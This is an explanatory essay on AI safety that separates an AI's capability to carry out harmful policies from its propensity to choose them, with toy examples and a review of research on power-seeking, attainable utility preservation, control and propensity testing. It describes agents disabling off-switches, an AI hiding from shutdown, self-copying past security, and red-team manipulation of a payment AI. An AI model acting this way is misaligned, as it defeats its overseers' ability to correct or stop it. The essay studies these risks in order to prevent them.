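# Whether an AI could carry out a harmful policy and whether it would choose to

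## The two questions and a small example

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Many arguments in the field start with a harmful course of action, such as an AI copying itself off its developer's computers or teaching a stranger to make a weapon. We can then ask whether the AI could do this at all, and whether it would, meaning whether the process that selects the AI's actions would ever select this one.

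The two questions can have different answers. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) separate a model's capabilities from its propensities, or behavioural tendencies. Roughly, a model is capable of something if it would usually succeed when it tried. Their example is a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. A tester could correctly report both that this model has the knowledge and that it refuses to share it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect tendencies to matter more as AI systems improve, because limits on capability will then prevent fewer dangerous behaviours.

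Everyday English often uses the same words for what an AI could do and what it would choose to do. "This model can deceive its users" may mean that the model has the skill to deceive them, or that they should expect it to. People also use "dangerous" both for a loaded gun in a locked drawer and for a man who has threatened his neighbours. A little notation keeps the two meanings separate.

### The questions stated exactly

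A *policy* is a rule for what an AI does in every situation it could meet, including those that never come up. An office worker's policy, for example, includes what she would do in a fire, even if there never is one. A *plan* is a policy for one task.

The *option space*, written Π, is the set of policies an AI could carry out, given its abilities, tools and surroundings. For example, a language model with no connection to a bank has no policies for sending payment orders in its option space, but connecting it to the bank's payment system adds many.

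H is the set of harmful policies in Π, if there are any. A *harmful policy* is one that would cause the harm under discussion if the AI carried it out in its actual surroundings. H therefore depends on which harm is being discussed. For example, a policy that leaks customer records belongs to H in a discussion of privacy but may not in a discussion of mass casualties. A policy can belong to H even if nothing in the AI aims at the harm.

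The *selection rule*, s, is whatever process in the AI settles which policy it carries out. The probability that the process gives to each policy is enough to describe it. If π stands for a single policy, s(π) is the probability that the AI carries out π, and these probabilities add up to 1 over the whole of Π. The probability that the AI carries out some harmful policy or other is the sum over the harmful ones:

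s(H) = Σ s(π), for all π in H.

The AI could do the harm exactly when H is not empty, so the first question has a yes-or-no answer. The answer to whether it would do the harm is s(H), a number between 0 and 1, so there is often no plain yes or no even when everyone agrees on the facts.

In this vocabulary, an AI "chooses" a policy if its selection rule led to that policy, whether or not it has desires or awareness. A program that looks up its next action in a fixed list has a selection rule, and so does one that forecasts the results of a thousand plans and compares them.

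One kind of selection rule has a special place in the literature. An *optimiser*, also called a maximiser, selects the policy with the highest expected score. The score is a function U that gives a number to every outcome, and the expected score of a policy is the average of those numbers, each weighted by how probable the outcome is if the AI follows that policy. A factory policy that yields 120 tonnes on half of all days and 100 tonnes on the other half has an expected output of 110. In the notation of Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wrote, the optimiser's policy is

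π* = argmax E[U | π], over all π in Π,

where "argmax" means the policy at which the expected score is greatest. Such a selection rule gives that policy a probability of 1 and every other policy a probability of 0, leaving ties aside. The model comes from decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the view that a decision-maker ought to maximise expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though it faces several serious challenges. Real AI systems need not work this way, and how closely any of them does is a matter for evidence.

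A *bounded design* is an AI built to stop short of the highest score. Examples are an agent with a capped goal, a satisficer and a quantilizer. In the version that Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes, a satisficer may carry out any policy whose expected score reaches a set threshold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer picks at random from the top few per cent of a trusted range of behaviour.

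### Ten policies for a chemical plant

Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant, and its score is the plant's expected output in tonnes a day. It has ten policies. Two of them are harmful because they would poison the river that supplies a nearby town's drinking water. No two policies have the same expected output, so each policy's output can serve as its name.

| Policy, by expected output (tonnes a day) | Harmful? |
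|---|---|
| 40 | No |
| 55 | No |
| 70 | No |
| 85 | No |
| 90 | No |
| 100 | No |
| 101 | Yes |
| 104 | No |
| 110 | No |
| 130 | Yes |

H contains two policies, 101 and 130. Because H is not empty, this AI could poison the river. An inspector can tell this from the right-hand column alone, without the outputs or knowing anything about how the AI decides.

Answering the second question requires both the outputs and a selection rule. If the AI is an optimiser, it gives the policy with the highest of the ten numbers, policy 130, a probability of 1. Since that policy is harmful, s(H) = 1. The right-hand column doesn't affect the choice. The AI would choose policy 130 whether or not it harmed the river, because the people who wrote the score counted only tonnes. MIRI describes a case with the same structure, in which an optimiser is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard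 for whether it causes a crash.

The table is much simpler than any real case. Nobody can list all the policies of an AI that writes software or answers email, and we could only guess the expected score of most of them. The right-hand column also records what is true of each policy in its actual surroundings, which the plant's owners may not know. Policy 101 stays in H even if they believe it is clean. Moving the town's water intake to another river would take it out of H, at least for the harm discussed here.

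### What an answer to one question implies about the other

If H is empty, the AI cannot choose a harmful policy. The sum that defines s(H) then has no terms, so it is 0 for every selection rule. Consider a bookkeeper who can read a company's accounts but cannot move money out of them. Her employer can rule out that she will transfer the balance to herself without knowing whether she is honest. This assurance is strong because it does not depend on anyone's character. It is also demanding, because H is empty only if no policy in the option space is harmful, and a single route that the employer has overlooked is enough to make that false. The assurance lapses when the option space grows, because the bookkeeper's honesty starts to matter once she can sign cheques.

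It also follows that if s(H) is greater than 0, H contains at least one policy. If an AI has carried out a harmful policy even once, that policy must have been available to it at the time, and no further test of its abilities is needed to establish this.

We can't infer from a non-empty H whether the AI would choose a harmful policy. A pharmacist has poisons in the stockroom, knows the fatal doses, and has customers who swallow what she hands them. She could poison one of them, but she does not. A murderer with the same training behind the same counter would have the same option space but a very different selection rule, so a customer could not tell which of the two was on duty by inspecting the stockroom.

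The same is true of the chemical plant. An AI that has the same ten policies but always runs policy 90 gives H a probability of 0, while the optimiser gives it 1. Other selection rules could give any probability in between, and all of them are compatible with H containing two policies. An argument from "it could" to "it would" therefore needs a premise about how the AI selects a policy. For the optimiser, the premise was that it takes the policy with the highest expected output, and the conclusion followed from that premise and the ten outputs. Without such a premise, the argument is incomplete, even if its conclusion is true.

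H may not be empty even if the AI has not chosen a harmful policy so far. A woman who has driven to work along a two-lane road for twenty years could have steered into the oncoming traffic on any morning. Her passengers can infer something about her from the fact that she never did, but nothing about where the car can be steered.

So her record is evidence about s(H), but it can be weaker than it looks. Suppose an AI selects a new plan for each task, and each plan independently has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. The chance that it completes 100 tasks without a harmful plan is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. A clean record of that length would therefore be unsurprising, even though the AI's operators would switch it off if they knew about the 1 per cent chance.

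A policy is a rule for every situation, but an observer sees only conduct in the situations that have come up. A pharmacist who means to poison one particular man, and who fills every other prescription correctly, is already following a harmful policy if that man is certain to come in next week. Until he comes in, her conduct is the same as an honest colleague's. So a record without harm does not strictly establish even that the AI has not yet chosen a harmful policy.

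### Where the distinction appears in the literature

Writers on AI risk have described this distinction in several ways. One comes from discussions of instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals an AI could have favour similar means, such as gaining resources. A to-do note at the end of Arbital's entry on that claim contains the phrase "convergent pressure, not convergent decision". Arbital's *Instrumental pressure* explains the reasoning with an imaginary AI called Clippy, which values only paperclips, and a variant called Clippy+, which also has a penalty for killing humans. For Clippy+, each paperclip is worth 1 unit of score, taking a human apart would yield 1,000 paperclips, and the penalty is 1,000,000. The net value is −999,000, so Clippy+ will not take a human apart if it has any better option. But the 1,000 paperclips still raise the expected score of that policy from −1,000,000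 to −999,000. Arbital calls this upward push pressure to do something, "without implying that the system necessarily does it".

In the terms used above, the policy of taking humans apart is in H, and s gives it a probability of 0. The pressure still matters because if Clippy+ found a way to turn people into paperclips that did not count as killing them, the penalty would no longer apply, and a policy far down the ranking could rise to the top, even with a yield of only 900 paperclips. The notion of pressure assumes that the AI gives its options expected scores, and Arbital acknowledges that the notion becomes blurred where a fixed rule determines which options the AI considers. The probabilities in s do not depend on that assumption, which is one reason to define the second question by them.

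In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (February 2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two approaches to prevention. Option control means shaping an AI's options in desirable ways, and motivation control means shaping its motivations. Both belong to a larger framework for working out when seeking power would be rational for an AI. Carlsmith compares them to how societies deal with crime. Societies make theft difficult and unlikely to succeed, and they also teach children that it is wrong, and both affect the crime rate.

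Besides emptying H, option control in Carlsmith's sense includes measures that leave a harmful policy available but make it less likely to succeed, and measures that make the best harmless policy more attractive to the AI. Both can lower s(H) without removing any policy from H, because the result of a selection rule that compares policies depends on how attractive each one is. At the plant, if the owner found a clean way to produce 140 tonnes a day, policy 130 would still be available, but the optimiser would no longer pick it.

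Carlsmith also describes developers who know that their AI could break through the security around it and copy itself elsewhere, and who are counting on it not wanting to. These developers already know that the answer to the first question is yes, so their safety depends on s(H).

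## When a harmful policy is available to an AI

Whether H is empty depends on what it means for a policy to be available, and people use "available", "can" and "capable" in several senses. For example, a text-only assistant might answer questions for the caretaker of an office building. It is connected only to the caretaker's screen, and the caretaker does what it recommends. The harm is a flood in the basement, where the firm keeps its paper records. Anyone can start one from a wall panel by entering a six-digit code and opening the main sprinkler valve.

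### Four senses of "available"

A harmful policy is *expressible* if some sequence of outputs would cause the harm. A twenty-word message that gives the right code and tells the caretaker to open the valve would flood the basement, so the flood is expressible even if nobody ever writes that message. The flood would not be expressible if the caretaker always called the sprinkler company before touching the panel and the company always stopped him. Whether a policy is expressible therefore depends partly on the person who reads the outputs.

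A policy is *deliverable* if the AI has the tools and permissions to carry it out. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates an AI's affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its permissions, the authorisations to use them. To post on a social media site, for example, an AI needs both access to the site and permission to post there. The caretaker's assistant may write any text and the screen displays it, so the flood is deliverable. An inspector who checked only for software connections to the sprinklers would find none, and might miss that the assistant can act through the caretaker. If the firm let the assistant choose only from fifty prewritten replies about radiators, the flooding message would no longer be deliverable.

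Two copies of the same model can have different permissions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts permissions as part of an AI's deployment environment, separate from its capabilities and propensities. The report's examples include permission to execute code, start financial transactions and open accounts online.

A policy is *findable* if the AI could work it out with the knowledge and computing time it has. If the assistant does not know the code, a guess has a one in a million chance of being right, so guessing does not make the flood findable. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with a lottery. There is a policy under which you buy the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. However, a policy covers a whole conversation, so the assistant could ask the caretaker for the code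 in one message and use it in the next. If he would read it out, the flood is findable.

Finally, a policy is *considered* if it comes up as the AI decides what to do. When the caretaker asks about a rattling radiator, the assistant may compare bleeding the radiator with tightening its bracket and never form a plan that involves the sprinklers. Carlsmith lists considering such options as a separate condition for an AI to seek power against its developers' wishes. He adds that a search over plans can miss some that the AI would have liked as well as some that it would not, so an AI that has not considered a harmful plan has not necessarily rejected it.

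| Sense | Is the flood available to an assistant that does not know the code? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expressible | Yes | The caretaker never acts on messages about the panel |
| Deliverable | Yes | The firm allows only fifty fixed replies about radiators |
| Findable | Only if the caretaker would reveal the code | He does not know the code either, or somebody uploads a manual that contains it |
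| Considered | Probably not, when the question is about a radiator | He asks how to test the sprinklers |

The option space Π depends on both an AI's abilities and its tools, so a policy belongs to Π if the AI could find it and carry it out. The selection rule covers whether the AI considers the policy. If an AI chooses only among policies it has considered, every other policy has a probability of 0 but remains in Π.

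Whether a policy causes harm can depend on luck. The assistant can certainly carry out the policy "guess a code", which has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a flood. Whoever draws up H has to decide how small a chance to ignore. The owner of one building could reasonably ignore this chance, but a company that runs the same assistant in a million buildings should expect about one flood if each assistant guesses once.

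The word "capability" is used in more than one of these senses. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, uses it for the actions a system can execute with the tools and resources it has. *The Loss of Control Playbook* uses it for what a system can do under ideal conditions, when testers have brought out its best performance and given it enough resources. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites Harding and Sharadin's philosophical account, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Two inspectors who use different definitions could agree on every fact about the caretaker's assistant and still disagree about whether it has the capability to flood the building.

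An AI can also cause harm without being able to do so reliably. On Harding and Sharadin's account, an assistant with a one-in-fifty chance of causing a flood on each attempt lacks the capability to cause one. But if it made fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one flood would be about 64 per cent.

### Showing that a harmful policy is available, or that none is

One demonstration is enough to prove that a harmful policy is available. A tester could build a replica of the panel, ask the assistant to cause a flood, and watch the caretaker open the valve on the assistant's instructions. How much this proves depends on what she supplied. If she put the code in her request, she has shown that the instructions would work, but not that the assistant could have found the code without her. If the assistant fails, she has learned only that one attempt failed. This problem recurs in tests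 of current models.

To show that no harmful policy is available, she needs to establish a claim about every policy in Π. She can do this in two ways without trying them all.

One is a proof over a restricted set of actions. If the AI has only fifty fixed replies, the tester could read them all in a few minutes, but she could not read every conversation, because there are 50^20, or about 10^34, possible conversations of twenty replies. She needs a general argument, for example, that the caretaker opens the valve only after reading a message that mentions it, and none of the fifty replies mentions it.

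Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, presents a method of this kind for AI systems made of several components. The analyst lists the system's starting capabilities and the rules by which some capabilities together produce others, then applies the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. Spera calls the result the closure and proves that a plan for reaching a goal exists exactly when the goal is in the closure. In his example, a travel-booking system starts with access to the customer's profile and the ability to interpret requests. Five rounds add ten more capabilities, the last of which is a discounted package that requires a flight, a hotel and insurance.

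If the flood lies outside the closure, the analyst has proved that the system cannot cause it, provided her list of rules is complete. A missing rule, such as "the caretaker reads out the code when asked", can make the conclusion false even if the proof contains no mistake.

Spera's main theorem shows that AI systems that cannot cause harm separately can sometimes cause it together. If one AI can read the building's manual but cannot talk to the caretaker, and another can talk to the caretaker but does not know the code, neither can cause a flood alone, but they can if they exchange messages. Approving each system separately therefore does not justify approving the pair. Spera, who works at a company and has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the mathematical observation is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. In a sample of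 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, he found that 42.6 per cent of those using several tools had at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure is evidence that combination is common, but not that it is often harmful.

The other way to show that no harmful policy is available is to remove something that every harmful policy requires. If a plumber cuts out the only pipe that brings water to the basement, no message from the assistant can flood it, and nobody needs to list the possible messages. This works only if every flood would need that pipe and the assistant cannot get it restored. Closing a tap would not be enough, because the assistant could tell the caretaker to open it again.

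*The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends giving an AI only the affordances and permissions that its task requires, because researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would let an AI escape human control, at what level, or in which combinations. It also warns that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access, or get around the restrictions in ways that nobody can yet foresee. It predicts that companies and governments will loosen the restrictions anyway, because an AI with wider access is more useful to them.

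### Why absence is harder to show for a more capable AI

An inspector can check the routes to harm that she knows about, but an AI that knows more than she does about the relevant field may find others. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reasons that since a human can think of switching off a misbehaving AI, an AI smarter than any human would think of it too and prepare for it. The AI might also think of routes that no human has thought of, and the inspector cannot check those one by one.

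Someone who claims that a harmful policy is unavailable to an AI can argue from the limits on its outputs or from its ignorance. If an AI can output only legal chess moves, and nothing else about the computer it runs on affects the world, its skill at chess doesn't add to its possible outputs. An argument from ignorance is much weaker. If the policy is unavailable only because the AI doesn't know a code, the argument fails once the AI learns the code, even if nobody has changed its tools.

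New tools, time and knowledge can each enlarge the option space. Suppose the firm connects the assistant directly to the sprinkler panel, which accepts one code every ten seconds. In an hour the assistant could try 360 codes, with a 0.036 per cent chance of finding the right one. In about 116 days it could try all one million. If it had a manual containing the code, it would need only one attempt. These additions never remove a policy from Π, because the AI can leave them unused. Many of the new policies may be harmless, so H does not necessarily grow with Π.

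### The heater and its thermostat

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, has an exact form of the difference between what a system could do and what it will do. Engineers describe a system by its state and by the controls that change the state. The reachable set contains every state to which some sequence of controls would lead:

Reach(x₀) = all states x such that some sequence of controls leads from x₀ to x.

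Here x₀ is the starting state. A real system usually has a controller, k, which is a rule that sets the controls according to the present state. The states that the system reaches under this controller form a second set:

Reachₖ(x₀) = all states x that the system visits from x₀ when k sets the controls.

The second set is always part of the first, since the controls that k sets are one of the possible sequences.

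In a simplified example, a heater in a closed cabinet has an on-off switch as its only control. The temperature rises by 1°C each minute the heater is on and falls by 1°C each minute it is off. It cannot fall below 15°C, the temperature of the room, or rise above 90°C, where the cabinet loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it. Starting from 15°C, someone at the switch could bring the cabinet to any whole number of degrees from 15 to 90. Reaching 90°C would take 75 minutes.

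If we add a thermostat that switches the heater on below 21°C and off at 21°C, the cabinet warms to 21°C, cools to 20°C, and repeats this cycle. With the thermostat, it reaches only temperatures from 15°C to 21°C.

Suppose that anything above 60°C would ruin the cabinet's contents. A policy here is a rule that sets the heater on or off at each temperature, and the selection rule gives the thermostat's policy. H contains the harmful policy "always on", but the heater does not carry it out while the thermostat works.

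One day the switch sticks in the "on" position while the cabinet is at 21°C, and 69 minutes later the cabinet reaches 90°C. The set of temperatures it could reach under some control is the same as the day before, but the controller has changed, and so have the temperatures the cabinet would actually reach.

With 76 temperatures, there are 2^76 possible on-off rules. To heat the cabinet past 60°C, a rule must have the heater on at every temperature from 15 to 60, which is true of about one rule in 70 trillion. Yet one stuck switch produced such a harmful policy. We cannot tell from how many policies in Π are harmful which one the system will follow, either normally or after a fault.

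The owner could fit a fuse that permanently cuts the power at 40°C. If the fuse always works, no controller can take the cabinet above 40°C. An engineer who allows for the fuse failing has to put the limit back at 90°C. A reachable set therefore depends on which parts the engineer treats as fixed. Similarly, an AI's permissions limit its option space only if the AI cannot change the software that enforces them or persuade someone else to change it.

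### Power as average achievable value

A reachable set lists states but does not measure how much an AI could do with them. Turner and colleagues propose a way to measure this, based on the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For example, money gives a person power in this sense, and being tied up takes it away.

They describe the AI's surroundings as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a number that the AI collects on every step it spends there. Rewards further in the future count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest discounted total that any policy could collect from state s. The measure averages this over a range of goals D:

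POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)], with R drawn at random from D.

The reward R(s) is subtracted because the AI is already in state s and cannot control that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the discounted total into a reward per step, so the result does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose D gives every state an independent reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If the AI has been shut down for good, it stays in one state with some reward r, so its optimal value is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so the POWER of the shut-down state is 1/2. If the AI can instead either stay where it is for good or move to a second state and stay there, it can collect whichever reward is larger for each goal. The larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the POWER of this state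 is 2/3. With n states to settle in, POWER would be n/(n + 1).

How long the AI can remain in a state also matters. Turner and colleagues consider an AI that can stay in the first of two states or alternate between them, but cannot stay in the second. It can reach as many states as before, but its POWER falls below 2/3, to about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

These figures assume that the AI can work out the best policy for every goal, which is why the lottery example is a problem for the measure. To allow for ignorance, Turner and colleagues replace the best policy with the best one that the AI knows about. In their example, an AI can go left, towards two possible endings, or right, towards three. Two of the endings on the right are hidden, each reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. If all rewards are between 0 and 1 as before, an AI that knows nothing and acts at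 random averages 1/2. Once it has learned about everything except the hidden endings, it can choose the best of three endings and averages 3/4. With full knowledge it can choose the best of five and averages 5/6. The AI has more choice on the left until it finds the hidden endings and more on the right afterwards, so an inspector who ranked the two directions by what it can do today would have to reverse the ranking once it found them.

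The POWER formula finds the best result for each goal separately and averages over all of D, so it does not depend on a particular AI's goal or selection rule. A high POWER therefore does not imply that the AI will use its options, or even move towards states with more of them. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. For goals drawn at random from D, the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, because for most goals the extra options are a detour. Their theorems about power-seeking need further conditions on how the options are arranged. POWER also depends on D, so if D contains only a goal that rewards being shut down, the shut-down state has the highest POWER.

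### Penalising changes in what an AI could do

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) bases an AI's reward partly on what the AI could do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli designed it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) for cases in which developers have given an AI the wrong reward function and will want to correct it later. A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment makes many goals harder to reach, probably including the one its developers meant. AUP therefore gives the AI several auxiliary goals, which may be random, and penalises actions that change its ability to reach them.

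For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the largest discounted total that the AI could collect for that goal if it first took action a in state s. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, over all auxiliary goals,

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), over all auxiliary goals,

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s).

R is the reward for the assigned task, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, with values of 10, 8 and 6 if the robot does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner would change them to 7, 8 and 3. The penalty is 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 and the scale is 24. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the push reduces the robot's reward by about 0.17.

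The vertical bars in the formula mean that increases in ability count as well as decreases. Nobody minds if the robot becomes better at the right task, but some increases are a problem. Suppose the robot is about to be switched off and hides to prevent it. Compared with being off, hiding increases its ability to reach nearly every goal, so a penalty for decreases alone would not apply. An earlier method, relative reachability, penalises only reductions in the states that an AI can reach, and Turner and colleagues show that it is a special case of theirs.

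"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" compares several versions of its method, AUP, in five small grid worlds, each with a possible side effect such as wedging a crate in a corner or bumping into a person. An ordinary learning agent caused the side effect in three of the five. An agent using a version of AUP that looked several steps ahead avoided it in all five. In the world with an off-switch, agents disabled the switch when they used either relative reachability or a version of AUP that penalised only decreases in attainable utility.

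The version of AUP that compared its options only one step ahead also disabled the off switch. If the robot does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so waiting barely reduces its ability to stay on. At the discount rate in the experiments, 0.996, the goal "stay switched on" is worth 250 if the robot disables the switch and 249 if it waits. The penalty was the difference between these values, 1, but it would have been 250 if the comparison had been with being off. Turner reports that AUP also worked in larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, though he does not claim to have a method that reliably prevents AI systems from seeking power.

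Unlike POWER, AUP is meant to affect what an AI chooses, but the AI could still take an action with a large penalty if the task reward were larger. If λ is too high, the AI may not do its task at all. In the grid worlds, agents with λ above 1 never reached the goal.

The penalty also applies to changes from what would happen if the AI did nothing. If the caretaker's assistant already knows the code, it isn't penalized for continuing to know it, and the flood remains available. The penalty for harming somebody else may also be small if the harm hardly affects what the assistant could do afterwards. For example, destroying the records in the basement might add nothing to the penalty if they have no bearing on any of the assistant's auxiliary goals.

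## What it means that an AI would choose a harmful policy

Suppose a school uses an AI to pay its bills. The AI can send money to any bank account, so it could pay somebody the school doesn't owe. Whether it would do so depends on the circumstances. When an invoice matches an order in the school's records, the AI pays the right firm almost every time. But if a thief sends an email in the head teacher's name, giving a new account number and warning that the builders will walk out unless they are paid within the hour, the same AI may send the money to that account.

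The claim "it would pay a thief" is therefore incomplete until we state the conditions. Let c be the context in which the AI selects a plan, including the request, the people involved and any sign that somebody is checking. The school's AI selects a new plan for each bill, and s(H | c) is the probability that the plan is harmful in context c. For example, s(H | c) might be 1 in 10,000 for an ordinary invoice and 1 in 5 for an urgent email. If one bill in 1,000 comes with such an email, about 3 payments in 10,000 will go to the wrong account. If thieves hear about the weakness and send more emails, the losses will rise even though the AI has not changed.

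A claim like this can be true even if the context never comes up. The school may never receive an urgent email from a thief, but if it did, the AI would have a 1 in 5 chance of paying.

### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

Philosophers call a property of this kind a disposition. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something hit it hard enough, even if nothing ever does. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, and that they differ in which features of the context matter. A capability varies with the demands of a task, which make the behaviour easier or harder. A propensity varies with incentives, which make the system more or less inclined to attempt it. In both cases the thing to measure is a probability:

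p(v | c, θ).

Here v is the behaviour, c is the context, and θ represents the system properties that affect the result. If v is "carries out a harmful plan", this probability is s(H | c) for a system with properties θ.

To measure a disposition, a tester keeps the system the same and varies the context. Voudouris and colleagues sketch how she could do this for arithmetic by varying the number of steps in a problem, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, and recording how often the system answers correctly. The results form a curve, or a surface if she varies several features at once. For a propensity to give forbidden advice, she would vary how urgent the user's need appears, whether he offers a moral justification, and whether anything suggests that the conversation is being observed, none of which makes the advice harder to write.

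"Incentive" here means any feature that changes how inclined a system is to do something. The system need not want anything or expect a reward.

The distinction is useful at the school because the AI might pay a thief for either of two reasons. It may have failed to recognise the email as a forgery, or it may have had doubts and paid anyway because the matter was urgent. A tester could vary the quality of the forgery while keeping the urgency constant, and then do the reverse. If only the quality of the forgery affects whether the AI pays, the school needs an AI that is better at detecting fraud. If urgency affects the result even with crude forgeries, better detection may not help.

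The tester must also decide which system she is measuring. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a fragile glass is still fragile inside a protective box, although the glass and box together may survive a fall. Similarly, a language model might write harmful instructions that a filter then blocks. The school can learn what to expect from the filtered product by testing it, but not what the model would do if someone removed the filter.

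### Benchmark averages and red-team successes

Voudouris and colleagues argue that the usual tests of AI systems do not measure dispositions. Developers mostly test capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and report the share that a model solves. The MATH benchmark, for example, contains 12,500 competition problems, but a score of 62.5 per cent on it does not show which features of a problem make the model fail. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. If five react, the tea scores 62.5 per cent. Hotter tea would score higher, but the same tea would get a different score from a different set of indicators.

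Two models with the same average score can also have very different abilities. Suppose a test has fifty sums with three-digit numbers and fifty with eight-digit numbers. One model solves all the three-digit sums and none of the eight-digit ones, while another solves half of each. Both score 50 per cent, but a shopkeeper adding up three-digit takings could rely only on the first.

A common test of propensities is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. Voudouris and colleagues object that the testers try only a few extreme contexts, so a success does not show whether the system would behave the same way in others. A tester at the school might write forty different emails before one gets the AI to pay a false invoice. She would then know that s(H | c) is greater than 0 for the fortieth email, but not how quickly the probability falls as the emails become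 less urgent, or how this AI compares with another.

The argument is sound for measuring dispositions, but both kinds of test have other uses. An average can be a good forecast when future cases resemble the test cases. If the school tests the AI on 1,000 randomly chosen past bills and it misdirects two, the school can expect a similar error rate on next term's bills without knowing why the errors occur. The forecast will fail if the mix of contexts changes, for example because thieves start sending more emails.

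A red-team success shows that a harmful plan was available to the AI. It can also matter more than the AI's typical behavior when an attacker chooses the context. For example, if only one of forty emails gets the AI to help a thief, the thief can send that one.

The alternative that Voudouris and colleagues propose requires knowing which features of a context matter for an AI's dispositions. They acknowledge that no mature theory specifies these features, and they call their approach "not a finished methodology". It is especially hard to apply to the worst harms, since a tester cannot ask an AI to design a working virus to see whether it will. They suggest measuring behaviour in safe contexts and extrapolating, as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. But engineers can rely on records of similar materials that people have tested until they broke. No such record exists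 for AI systems, and a probability of harmful behaviour that hardly changes under mild incentives might rise steeply under strong ones.

Researchers can also easily measure the wrong behaviour. Voudouris and colleagues introduce one of their examples as a propensity for honesty under pressure, but they would count instances of giving forbidden advice, which could be perfectly honest.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, have put part of this programme into practice. More capability generally helps with a task, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. They therefore assign each test question a band, from b₁ to b₂, and model the chance of a correct answer as

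P(correct) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

In this formula, θ is a single number that measures the strength of the system's propensity. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply it rises, and A scales the result so that its maximum is 1. The chance of a correct answer is high when θ is well inside the band and falls towards 0 on either side.

For example, a system that prefers red to blue might be asked to choose whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong answer. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger preference does. A tester can estimate how strong the preference is from the questions the system gets wrong.

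Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that taking propensities into account slightly improved predictions of how models would perform on unfamiliar benchmarks. But the four traits they tested were mild: a preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, introversion, and willingness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. A method that works for these traits may not work for a tendency to steal or deceive.

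Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since extended the list to 28 propensities, including the need for power and Machiavellianism. One AI model wrote 8,376 questions, each with an intended band, and another judged the band without seeing the intended one. On a seven-level scale, the two agreed exactly on both ends of the band for 30.5 per cent of the questions, and to within one level for 83.2 per cent. This was a check on the questions and did not estimate any AI system's propensities. José Hernández-Orallo is an author of all three papers, so they are better seen as one research programme than as independent support for the same view.

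### When an AI would seek power

The dispositional account describes how the probability of a behaviour varies but does not explain why an AI would prefer a harmful option. Carlsmith explains this for one class of harm, in which an AI gains or keeps power in ways its developers did not intend. He lists three sets of conditions for the central cases.

The first set of conditions concerns agency. The AI must be able to search over plans, compare them by some criteria and carry one out. Its behaviour in the case at hand must also result from such a search. An AI that can plan may still act without planning, just as a man who plans his holidays carefully may shout at another driver on impulse. The AI must also consider at least one plan that involves seeking power, and stick to its chosen plan long enough to complete it.

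The second set of conditions concerns motivation. The AI must care at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, because otherwise power would not help it achieve anything. It must also care over a long enough period. If it has ten minutes to finish a piece of code, breaking into other computers for extra processing power may take longer than the task.

Finally, the incentive condition requires that seeking power be the better option overall by the AI's own standards. This condition is easy to overlook because an AI can have some reason to seek power without having enough. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To predict what he would do,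 we need to know everything he cares about and how much.

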